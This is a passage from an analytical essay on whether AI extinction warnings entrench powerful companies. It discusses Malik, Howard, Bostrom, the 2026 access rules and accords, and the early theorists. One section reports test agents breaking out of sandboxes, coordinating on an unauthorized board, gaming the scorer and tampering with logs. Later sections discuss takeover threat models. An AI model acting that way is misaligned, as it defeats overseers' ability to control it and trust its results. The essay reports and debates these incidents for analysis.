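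Malik named the Egbert manoeuvre after this king. It means insisting that a technology is so dangerous that a select few must control it, free from democratic pressure. He links the novel to the dispute at the time over who should vote. In 1914, no women and only about three in five men in Britain could vote for Parliament. Malik quotes Beatrice Webb, of the socialist Fabian Society, who wondered whether it was "even safe" to trust the masses with the ballot box. He reports that Wells thought the common man "a violent fool in social and public affairs". He sees a similar disdain in the biologist Richard Dawkins, who complained after the Brexit referendum that it was unfair to leave such a complex decision to "unqualified simpletons".

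The novel supports Malik on the main point. Egbert's council discusses a constitution, finds it convenient to postpone it indefinitely, and goes on governing. When the American president says that sovereignty resides with the people, Egbert tells him no. But Malik describes the king as speaking "menacingly" about silence, whereas Wells wrote him as cheerful and talkative, a democrat in theory who has never noticed that other people carry everything for him. Egbert doesn't claim to be especially wise, and he doubts that the council's ninety-three members are any abler than a "casually selected body" of the same size. They take over because the danger is urgent and they happen to be in charge already.

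That makes Egbert a better model for AI executives than the educated, scientific elite of Malik's summary. The executives only need to believe that somebody will build superintelligence soon and that they happen to be ahead, not that they are the best people in the world to build it.

The danger is also real in the novel. The King of the Balkans pretends to submit, hides a store of atomic bombs and sends an aeroplane to blow up the council. The council's pilots force it down and find three bombs on board. The king's subjects, mostly illiterate peasants who have no idea what the bombs can do, back him enthusiastically. This portrayal gives some support to Malik's view of what Wells thought of common people. But anyone who rejects the Egbert manoeuvre still has to explain what should have happened to the bombs.

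By 1921 Wells had less faith that an elite would save the world. In a new preface he wrote that his dream of highly favored men volunteering to reshape the world had "thus far remained a dream". He now found the idea of a world peace only in "the labour class, and the labour class alone". He was still not enthusiastic about popular rule, because he expected this route to peace to involve a violent revolution that might destroy society.

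### OpenAI becomes less open

Malik's modern example is OpenAI. In 2015 the journalist Steven Levy asked its founders whether sharing AI widely might empower a Dr Evil. Altman answered that Dr Evil would gain more if only a few people controlled the technology. But when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it kept the model's inner workings secret. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, defended the secrecy as a way to stop people with bad intentions from doing great harm. Malik concluded that fear of the technology had become an excuse to avoid scrutiny.

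Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, alleging that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing some of his old emails. In one exchange from January 2016, Musk replied "Yup" to an email in which Sutskever wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. Sutskever explained in the same email that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science".

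Malik quotes this exchange accurately. He adds that all the board members had agreed on it from the beginning, but one email and a one-word reply are little evidence for that. The date gives his claim some support, because OpenAI was only a few weeks old.

Sutskever was responding to a blog post about a sudden leap in AI. He reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He gave this reason in private, years before OpenAI had much to hide, which counts against the idea that the company invented the danger later as a pretext. But OpenAI's account of the email breaks off mid-sentence. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* prints the rest, where Sutskever calls sharing everything the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". So at least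 one founder saw the early openness partly as a way to hire people.

An older email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, is closer to Egbert's reasoning. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Egbert's council also took control in the name of the whole world, and neither plan gave the world much say.

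The founders soon quarreled over which of them should be in charge. According to OpenAI, Musk asked in 2017 for majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and the others refused because they thought no individual should have absolute control. Malik calls Musk's lawsuit a power struggle within Silicon Valley, and the emails support that reading. They are also decent evidence for part of the function claim, because they show that the founders treated danger as a reason to withhold knowledge and decided this among themselves. They don't establish whether the secrecy prevented any harm.

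### The people who hold the technology

On 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety's statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They accepted that some future system might go rogue, but argued that a "rogue human" with a machine's help would probably do the same harm much earlier. They thought the greatest risks in the history of technology had come from people who used it to gather wealth and power. In their view, the executives who had signed the statement were well placed to do that, and wanted both to profit from bringing people fire and to "be trusted as the firefighters". The rules these executives proposed, they said, would strengthen their position.

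Lazar and colleagues also argued that any signer who believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down the data centers and hand everything over to national governments. In 2023 they guessed that most signers thought runaway AI was still some way off, so the demand applied to few of them. It is harder to exempt the signers in 2026, when some of the people building the systems think the danger is only years away. Amodei's argument against leaving the field to worse companies may be sound, but he takes the same position as Egbert, that the danger is urgent and the people in charge should stay in charge.

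Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, worked out in detail how a safety rule could concentrate power. He was attacking a white paper that proposed government standards for the most capable models and discussed licenses for building them. Many of its authors, he noted, had connections to OpenAI or Google. His argument runs like this:

1. A capable model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that such a tool will never do harm.
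2. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep people away from the model itself and offer them a narrow service, such as ChatGPT.
3. The company's own staff still have the full model, which they can study, retrain and use to build the next one.
4. If models become extremely powerful, those people become extremely powerful too.
5. Everyone who wants power then tries to steal a model, spends $100 million or so to train one, or seeks a job at the company or the licensing board.

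Howard thought the unelected licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. He also cited "elite panic", sociologists' term for elites' tendency to assume that ordinary people will behave badly in a disaster and need controlling. His example, from the writer Rebecca Solnit, is the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, after which the public turned against one-party rule and civil society revived. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard added that rules on releasing models for anyone to download and run would barely affect the biggest companies, because they mostly sell access and keep the models themselves.

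Howard's own remedy was to regulate the use of models but not their development. He reasoned that developing a model can't be harmful because a model can't cause harm until somebody uses it. The Hugging Face attack makes this hard to defend, because it began in a test rather than with a customer. Howard could reply that a test is a kind of use, but then every developer uses its models dangerously before the public sees them, and a rule about use would have to apply inside the laboratory. His argument about power still stands because it doesn't depend on the claim that development is harmless.

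Bouzid (2026), in *Why The Elite Class Wants You to Fear AI*, thinks elites have something different to lose, a position that depends on credentials and access. With AI, he argues, a person with a laptop can build what used to take a team, funding and connections. One developer can write a tool that tracks gig workers' taxes, and a warehouse worker can fix a shift schedule that consultants never understood. Someone with a good idea and clumsy prose can get help to write like a well-connected graduate. He says this makes these elites, the "so-called 9.9%," uncomfortable, "hence the outcry from those who have most to lose."

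Bouzid doesn't name anyone who raised the alarm for this reason, and his explanation doesn't fit the best-known warners. Altman and Amodei sell the tools the warehouse worker uses. Management consultants have more to fear from that worker, but they didn't write the extinction statement. Bouzid also grants that AI in the hands of giant companies becomes "almost inevitably a weapon of mass destruction", so he too wants people to fear AI, or at least its owners. His argument is more useful as a supplement to Howard's. Even if AI does let people do without credentials and connections, they often rent that ability from a company that can withdraw it.

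Howard was betting that most people are not malicious and that many defenders with powerful models would outmatch a few attackers. That bet would fail for some technologies, and Bostrom wrote a paper about the consequences.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) comes closer than anything else in this literature to explicitly making the kind of argument the critics fear. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons were a gray ball, because they need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

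He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime. No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly hurt them. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

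If one person in a million would use a nuclear weapon that was easy to make from glass and metal, that is about eight thousand people today, each able to destroy a city. Punishment wouldn't deter them, and nobody could remove all the world's glass and metal. Bostrom therefore concludes that the only solution is "preventive policing", which means stopping people while they are still preparing. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious movements to a "freedom officer". He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

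He thinks the world would also need strong global governance if the danger came from states, or if some states refused to police their people. If a biological weapon could kill billions, he argues, a country that rejected the surveillance because it valued personal freedom too highly would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates. Under his hypothesis, one superpower would be enough if it were so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, whereas Egbert's council included representatives of several powers.

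Bostrom's recommendations are much more modest. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He writes that it gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but he "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of reasons for and against. He names some of the risks, including that better social control could help despotic regimes "protect themselves from rebellion" and that political progress might end for good if a special interest group captured a world government. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials, checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories and strengthening the treaty against biological weapons.

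Bostrom does not advocate the Panopticon, but he gives critics grounds for unease. He admits that he devotes almost no space to its drawbacks. He considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", and argues that the risk might be worth accepting. He would limit the policing to acts that a very large majority of the population strongly condemns, adding in brackets that "power-weighted domestic stakeholders" should condemn them too. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted the premise that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and pointed to the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance.

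The Panopticon is meant for weapons that people could make at home. The AI systems in the extinction warnings have so far needed vast data centers that only a few companies can afford, and a government can inspect those companies without making everyone wear a camera. Howard disputes this. He thinks people could train a large model together on home computers, since gamers own the same kind of chip, and he cites the policy researcher Yo Shavit, who calls policing personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". As long as a dangerous model takes a data center to train, a government can control the danger by controlling the companies. If a gaming computer were enough, anyone who took the warnings seriously would face something like Bostrom's choice between intense surveillance and catastrophe.

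### Who gets the 2026 models

In 2026 developers began to limit their models' most capable cyber functions, which find and exploit weaknesses in software, to selected users. The reasoning is that a tool for finding flaws in a bank's software helps whoever gets it first, so the bank should have it before attackers do. But limiting access means someone has to decide which banks and other users get it.

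The US government also wanted to see new models early. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a center at the Commerce Department evaluate their models before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a model before its release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the change "the AI industry's latest victory" in avoiding heavier federal oversight.

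This is a mild version of what Malik described. Because a model is dangerous, a few may use it before everyone else, and the public doesn't decide who they are. It is mild because a month is short and the few include an elected government. But the government had to ask, and the industry was glad to give it less time.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Each company promises four layers of protection:

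1. Controls that monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and that keep the models from hacking anything unintentionally.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that reads the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

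Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to settle standards and best practices among themselves. It doesn't provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or prescribe a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," Trump told reporters, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

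Six companies will write their own standards and answer to committees of their own boards. This is a near-perfect example of what Lazar and colleagues describe, people who sell a dangerous product and also run the protection against it. Voters' only part in the arrangement was electing the president who signed.

It is much less clear whether the warnings brought this about. The companies controlled their models before the accord, and without it they would still control them but would have made one fewer promise of an outside audit. Self-policing evidently suits a company whether or not its head has warned of extinction, since the signers include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, neither of whom signed the 2023 extinction statement. Egbert told Firmin that things were too serious for elections, but nothing in the accord stops Congress from passing a law, and under its text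 some of its provisions could become binding. A company that wanted only to avoid oversight could also do so more easily by playing the danger down.

The evidence therefore supports the function claim more strongly for access than for regulation. Developers restrict access to the most powerful cyber capabilities because they are dangerous, and the restriction gives developers a power over other people that they wouldn't otherwise have. A more ordinary explanation for the weak rules of 2026 is that large companies tend to resist strong ones.

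### Plutonium, pathogens and public regulators

Democracies have long kept some dangerous things from most people. American law requires laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens to register with the government and have their staff vetted, and it bars people from keeping enough plutonium for a bomb at home. Elected legislators passed these laws and can change them, and few people feel less free because of them. Bostrom partly credits treaties and nonproliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states had nuclear weapons 73 years after Hiroshima. A defender of the warnings would say that if a model could help someone make a plague, restricting it is no more sinister than restricting access to the smallpox virus.

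The nuclear case is less reassuring than it looks, because although the United States stayed a democracy, its voters had little say in decisions about weapons that could have killed most of them. Many of the scientists who built the bomb wanted international control of atomic energy after the war, but Bostrom recounts that their views carried little weight because others had taken over nuclear policy. In a note, he recalls that the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, made nearly the same complaint that Malik makes about AI. He objected that a few designated experts could declare topics off-limits, and that this let the nuclear establishment carry on with business as usual.

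AI also differs from plutonium in a way that favors the critics. Howard points out that whoever controls a secret model through which people get their information can shape what those people believe. A license to hold plutonium gives a company no such influence. A rule that leaves secret models to a few companies might protect the public from attackers but also give those companies power over public opinion.

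Defenders can also point to what many of those giving the warnings ask for. The October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence made strong public support a condition for lifting the ban, so public silence would not count as consent. In 2023, Lazar and colleagues had similarly asked whether there was "anywhere, a democratic majority" for creating such systems at all. A treaty or a halt would take the technology away from the companies, which is hard to describe as serving their interests.

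Warnings of AI extinction could serve powerful people. In 2024, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honored researchers in the field, joined colleagues in calling for expert agencies "with the authority to act swiftly". An essay in New Humanist's Winter 2025 edition objects that speed leaves little room for public debate. Neither the British nor the American government created its AI safety institute through legislation. Researchers who proposed monitoring the world's computing power in 2024 warned that such a system could "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". The investor Peter Thiel called their proposal a blueprint for totalitarianism. He has money in AI companies, which shows that wealthy people can also have an interest in attacking the warnings.

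New Humanist suggests telling a legitimate restriction from a power grab by whether legislators debate it in public, people can challenge it, and it is limited in scope and reversible. The European Union's AI Act does fairly well on these standards, because the Parliament and the Council voted for it and people can complain about how officials apply it, although it has no expiry date to force a fresh decision. The White House Accord does badly on public debate but well on reversibility, since any signer can presumably withdraw. A worldwide halt could meet all of the standards or none, depending on how it was imposed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, has suggested that the United States should consider airstrikes on rogue data centers if international regulation fails. A parliament could vote for a treaty that allowed such strikes, but a president alone could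 also order them overnight.

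## The case for taking the warnings at face value

The critics explain where the warnings come from or whom they serve. Someone who believes the warnings can accept much of this and still ask whether AI might kill everyone. Believers often begin by pointing out that people with no AI to sell had worked out the argument decades before ChatGPT.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

In a 1951 talk about machines that could learn from experience, the mathematician Alan Turing said he expected them to "outstrip our feeble powers" soon after they began to think. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) recalls the prediction in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin. Turing also predicted that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought this fear was probably mistaken, but he still concluded that the machines would at some stage take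 control. He referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which a country has destroyed its machines to keep them from evolving past people. Turing had therefore already considered something close to Blix and Glimmer's explanation, that educated people fear a machine that could take away their standing, but he didn't base his prediction on it.

In 1960 the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener described the danger in *Science* in terms that AI researchers still use. He warned that a machine may act too fast for people to step in before it finishes, so they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He illustrated this with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice and his broom, which Blix and Glimmer use to describe capital.

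The critics' reading fits Wiener better than Turing, because Wiener compared the problem to slavery. A master wants a slave to be intelligent, so that he can help, but also wants him to obey. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," Wiener wrote. This may be the closest the early technical argument comes to describing a rebellious servant. But Wiener thought the conflict came from intelligence, since a helper clever enough to be useful will sometimes judge differently from its owner. He was also an unlikely spokesman for owners. In 1949 he wrote to the head of the auto workers' union, whose members had occupied the Flint plants twelve years earlier, to warn that automatic factories would put people out of work and to offer his help.

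I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing, added the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so human intelligence would soon be far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good opened his paper by claiming that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine soon, so he wasn't trying to frighten anybody.

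These dates rule out one version of the motive claim, that AI companies made up the danger to sell their products. They don't explain why a company repeats the argument now, since a business can use an old idea that others put forward honestly. They also don't show that the argument is true, and Turing, Wiener and Good had no machine remotely capable of what they described.

Yudkowsky, who later did the most to spread the argument, began as an enthusiast for superintelligence. At seventeen, he published a manifesto demanding one that would solve all of humanity's problems. Over the next decade, he came to fear it. He told Lovely that before ChatGPT, people who took Bostrom's *Superintelligence* seriously got funny looks outside certain Silicon Valley circles.

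But investors and founders did listen to Yudkowsky. Altman has credited him with helping DeepMind get early funding from Peter Thiel and with a "critical" role in the decision to start OpenAI. Many of his readers, including Altman, accepted his claim that superintelligence would be the most important invention ever but paid less attention to how hard he thought it would be to survive. His warnings therefore helped to create the AI companies, the opposite of what he wanted. This is a better example of function without motive than most of the critics' own.

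### People who gave something up

Some of the gravest warnings come from people who left the industry or want to see it stopped. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the research behind today's AI and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, with Yann LeCun. In May 2023 Hinton resigned from a senior job at Google to speak more freely about the possibility that AI would wipe out humanity. Bengio began to write about the same danger that month. He told Lovely that governments should outlaw attempts to create AI that is designed to look after its own interests and "could overpower us." A company that wanted friendly regulation would not ask for such a ban.

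Hinton and Bengio still have something at stake. If AI is the most dangerous invention in history, its pioneers are among the most important scientists in history. Bengio's warnings have also brought him public work, since the British government commissioned him in 2023 to lead a report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Hinton was 75 when he left Google, so he probably gave up less by resigning than a younger researcher would have. He had also been slower to take a stand in 2020, when Google forced out Timnit Gebru, the co-lead of its ethical AI team. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting her, but Hinton didn't. He later told CNN that her concerns weren't "as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over.

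They didn't speak for their whole field either. In 2023 Bengio guessed that the share of machine learning researchers paying attention to the question had risen from about 0.1 percent to perhaps 5 percent.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, went further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence. Yudkowsky told Lovely that he would put all AI hardware into a limited number of data centers under international supervision, where nobody, including militaries and the CIA, could build a superintelligence. No leading AI company could continue its current business under that rule.

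Yudkowsky and Soares gain from book sales, and the research institute they work for depends on donors who think the danger is real. Yudkowsky has also staked his reputation on the claim for about twenty years. But they have not always found an audience. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a journalist recalls that in May 2026 Soares was baffled that more reporters weren't writing about the threat. The journalist didn't write about it then either, because mass unemployment and the politics of data centers seemed more pressing.

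Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic when he issued his warning in September 2026. Stiennon (2026), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote in January that the methods for aligning AI systems with the people they serve don't fully work, and that developers probably won't fix them in time. Leaving a company removes one interest but can create another, because a researcher who resigns in public may hope for a job at a safety organization or want to be remembered for speaking up.

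Other people who give these warnings have never worked in the industry. In March 2026 a protester demanded in Fortune that governments shut down advanced AI development worldwide by controlling or eliminating the chips it runs on. The protester accused Anthropic of using a misleading story about a "race to the top" to justify doing the opposite. It is hard to see which owner would benefit from such a shutdown.

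All this is good evidence that many of the warners are sincere. But sincere people have predicted the end of the world many times.

### What the Hugging Face attack added

Believers long had to rely mostly on thought experiments, until the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave them a serious real-world example. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack, and had meant each one to work in its own sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet. The agents apparently broke out to get answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions during the attack, according to Lovely's *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*.

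Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They called their report a "brief independent investigation" (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary posted the next day that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were using a message board that nobody had authorized. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days working out together how to make the scoring program accept their cheated answers, and tried to tamper with logs.

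The attempt to tamper with logs matters most for the extinction argument. If a grader rejects answers obtained by cheating, hiding the cheating raises the score, much as delaying the shutdown raises the paperclip count. This gives some support to the argument's claim that a system will find steps that help it reach its goal but that its makers never wanted.

METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations.

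Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 471*). She meant a takeover that begins inside the AI company itself. Her figure describes how far the attack got, not the probability of a takeover, and the second half could be far harder than the first. The agents in July were trying to get a better test score. To take over anything permanently, they would have had to keep running after people found out, on computers that nobody could switch off, while companies and governments tried to stop them. To kill everyone, they would also have needed a physical means of doing it.

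The investigators were also limited in what they could learn. They used one of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help analyze thousands of pages of transcripts, and Platformer quotes them admitting that they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have noticed any.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, thinks people have misread the affair. He explains that an agent is a fairly simple program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, reports the result to the model and repeats. After thousands of rounds, the program will probably be doing something far from what anyone intended. The transcripts contain alarming lines, such as one in which an agent wrote that the operation was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and that "we should not". But Newport cites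 research showing that a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, and that models trained on science fiction tend to produce text that resembles it. He thinks the companies ran a reckless experiment to move up a leaderboard and should be liable for the damage. Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, similarly complains that stories about "rogue AI" hide avoidable human failures.

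Newport is right to distrust the quotations, but the break-in happened whatever the agents were "thinking". He first described the swarm as a few programs that each delegate work to helpers, then acknowledged after a closer look at the METR report that OpenAI had run many hundreds of separate loops. He added that the model was reportedly tuned toward cooperation, which makes the message board less surprising. It doesn't necessarily make the agents less dangerous, since cooperative agents are useful and companies will keep training them.

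Newport's explanation, that simple loops without intentions caused the break-in, also fits the extinction argument. Wiener's broom had no intentions either. A believer would say that if such loops can break into another company without anyone asking them to, people should worry about what they will do when the models get better. Newport himself proposes that companies stop running them.

The attack supports at least as strongly a more ordinary fear, that AI has become very good at hacking. Someone can accept this and still think extinction very unlikely. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) concluded that regulation would have to be global, that this feels impossible, and that defenders therefore need the best AI they can get.

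### Why a socialist might believe the warning

Lovely accepts much of what Blix and Glimmer say about profit and treats it as a reason to believe the warning. In early 2024 he complained that socialists discussed biased algorithms and lost jobs but had been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that AI could kill everyone.

He starts by arguing that, for an employer, a machine that could do any job and always obeyed would be the perfect worker, because it would never tire or need a break. The first company to build one could make enormous profits, so competition gives every company a reason to hurry and to spend less on safety. When a Bing search engine powered by OpenAI's technology appeared, Google rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, although Google employees had called it "a pathological liar". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said on a podcast that under such competitive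 pressure he didn't think intentions mattered much.

Lovely adds that attempts to shield AI from this pressure have failed. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 but stayed after Google raised their pay and stock awards. OpenAI's non-profit board had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors. When it fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered every employee a job, most of the staff threatened to accept, and Altman was back within a week. The board seems to have acted out of general mistrust of Altman rather than alarm about a particular model, so this isn't a clear case of safety competing with profit. But it shows that the board couldn't use its most important power once a lot of money was at risk.

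Taken at face value, the warnings are bad for the industry. Cotra told Lovely that believing in extinction risk is "a very anti-industry belief to have", because if companies are building something that will kill everyone, the law should restrict them very stringently. Lovely compares the companies to ExxonMobil, which knew by 1977 that its product was warming the climate and lied to the public about it. The comparison is imperfect, since heads of AI companies have warned the public of the danger themselves.

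His reporting also counts against the expression claim, because rich technologists disagree about whether to fear AI. If fear of revolt came from owning things, they should all have it. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, was worth about $120 billion and reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". The investor Marc Andreessen said that preventing AI that would have saved lives is a form of murder. Elon Musk, who owns companies as they do, has warned of extinction since 2014.

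Lovely sums up the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity", which claims too much. The Soviet Union was not capitalist, yet it built nuclear weapons, had the accident at Chernobyl and leaked anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed dozens of people. A government that feared a rival could race toward superintelligence just as carelessly. It is more convincing to say that most of those racing at present are companies, which would collect the profits while everyone shares the risk.

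His later writing pays more attention to who decides. In his essay on the Hugging Face attack, Lovely describes the industry's goal as a "universal labor-replacing machine" and calls the project "democratically illegitimate". He argues that everyone should have a say in whether anyone builds it, because its effects would be irreversible and would reach the whole species. He wants nobody to pursue it without strong public support and a scientific consensus on safety. His position combines Malik's complaint about power with Hinton's fear of extinction, which shows that the two are compatible.

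Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book *Obsolete*, begins with a software engineer who dreads hearing his colleagues ask, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then solves in minutes a problem that has stumped the team. The engineer is bothered less by the solution than by his colleagues no longer treating him as an authority. Blix and Glimmer would recognize this fear of demotion, but it is also based on an accurate view of what Claude can do.

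Lovely has his own stakes in the question. He has a book to sell, and he once received a grant for other journalism from EA Funds, which gets money from a foundation that is the leading funder of AI safety groups. He disclosed this in the 2024 article. The foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, so even the socialist version of the warning is distantly connected to a billionaire.

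### Concentrated power and loss of control

Some writers think people can fear both the machines and their owners. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) describes how one danger could lead to the other. He defines catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and permanent dictatorship. His assumptions are deliberately mild: no single country or company dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and nobody builds anything like the paperclip machine.

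His argument makes three claims:

1. AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and a greater concentration of wealth.
2. These harms will make one another much worse.
3. Together they will cause a catastrophe or amount to one.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Bales thinks some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with the others. Inequality and unemployment can lead to unrest, which weakens governments. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong. The rich may hardly notice these harms, because they can afford private hospitals and gated communities, and if they hold most of the power to act, little will be done.

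He thinks this could end in catastrophe if a few people, companies or states gained lasting control over everyone else. It could also happen if people handed more and more decisions to AI systems until nobody was in charge. Anyone who refused to do so would lose to a competitor who didn't. Many of those systems would serve a company's profits or a target such as national income, which can rise while people's lives get worse.

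The third way is a takeover by machines, and Bales admits there are reasons to doubt it. Future systems may not be eager or capable enough to seize power, and people may avoid building ones that are, or manage to resist them. But he thinks the other two dangers make a takeover easier. If powerful people have already given AI systems a lot of authority to act for them, a system needs less skill to seize the rest. The attempt is also less risky, so even a system with only a mild drive for power might try.

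On this view, the Egbert manoeuvre is itself a route to catastrophe, because leaving AI to a select few to prevent a takeover could bring about the first outcome and make the third more likely. The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick also argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could irreversibly damage democracy without malfunctioning, just by speeding up the concentration of capital.

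Bales claims only that his scenario is plausible enough to deserve study. He also leaves out most of the good that AI might do, such as helping defenders against hackers, because he is interested in how things could go badly wrong. If each of his three claims had an even chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, the chance of all three would be one in eight. That would still be alarming, but Bales gives no probabilities, and the real ones could be much lower.

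### The sceptics' answer on the substance

A sceptic can accept that the warners are sincere and the companies are dangerous and still reject the extinction argument. El Louadi (2025) does this in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He treats the argument as a chain from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, meaning goals that differ fatally from ours. He compares each step with what AI systems did from 2023 to 2025 and finds that none had happened. He thinks talk of extinction mainly distracts people from surveillance and the concentration of computing power.

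Most of his evidence concerns the intelligence explosion. He writes that no AI system had kept improving itself without people, and that human researchers made every major advance in model design. Progress followed a smooth curve as companies spent more on computing. Research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the annual gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. If machines were speeding up their own development, he argues, each improvement should be getting cheaper.

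El Louadi's figures are weaker than they look. He calculates the smooth curve in his main chart from the growth in computing power and an established formula that relates computing power to a model's error, not from measured performance, so it could hardly have shown a sudden jump. MMLU scores also can't exceed 100 percent, so a model that already gets nearly everything right can't gain another 16 points, however quickly it is improving. He also quotes a review that dismisses self-improvement as "irrelevant under current training regimes", but the review is missing from his list of references.

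Several of the sceptics' premises no longer hold. In 2023 LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta, told a debate audience, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." OpenAI has since built agents that attacked another company. Melanie Mitchell, Oren Etzioni and Sarah Myers West, three prominent sceptics, told Lovely for his 2024 article that they had seen no convincing evidence of AI systems becoming more autonomous. That position was reasonable then but no longer is. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that sceptics used to say AI would be dangerous only if someone could "magically" find billions of dollars' worth of computing power, but companies have since obtained that much by ordinary means.

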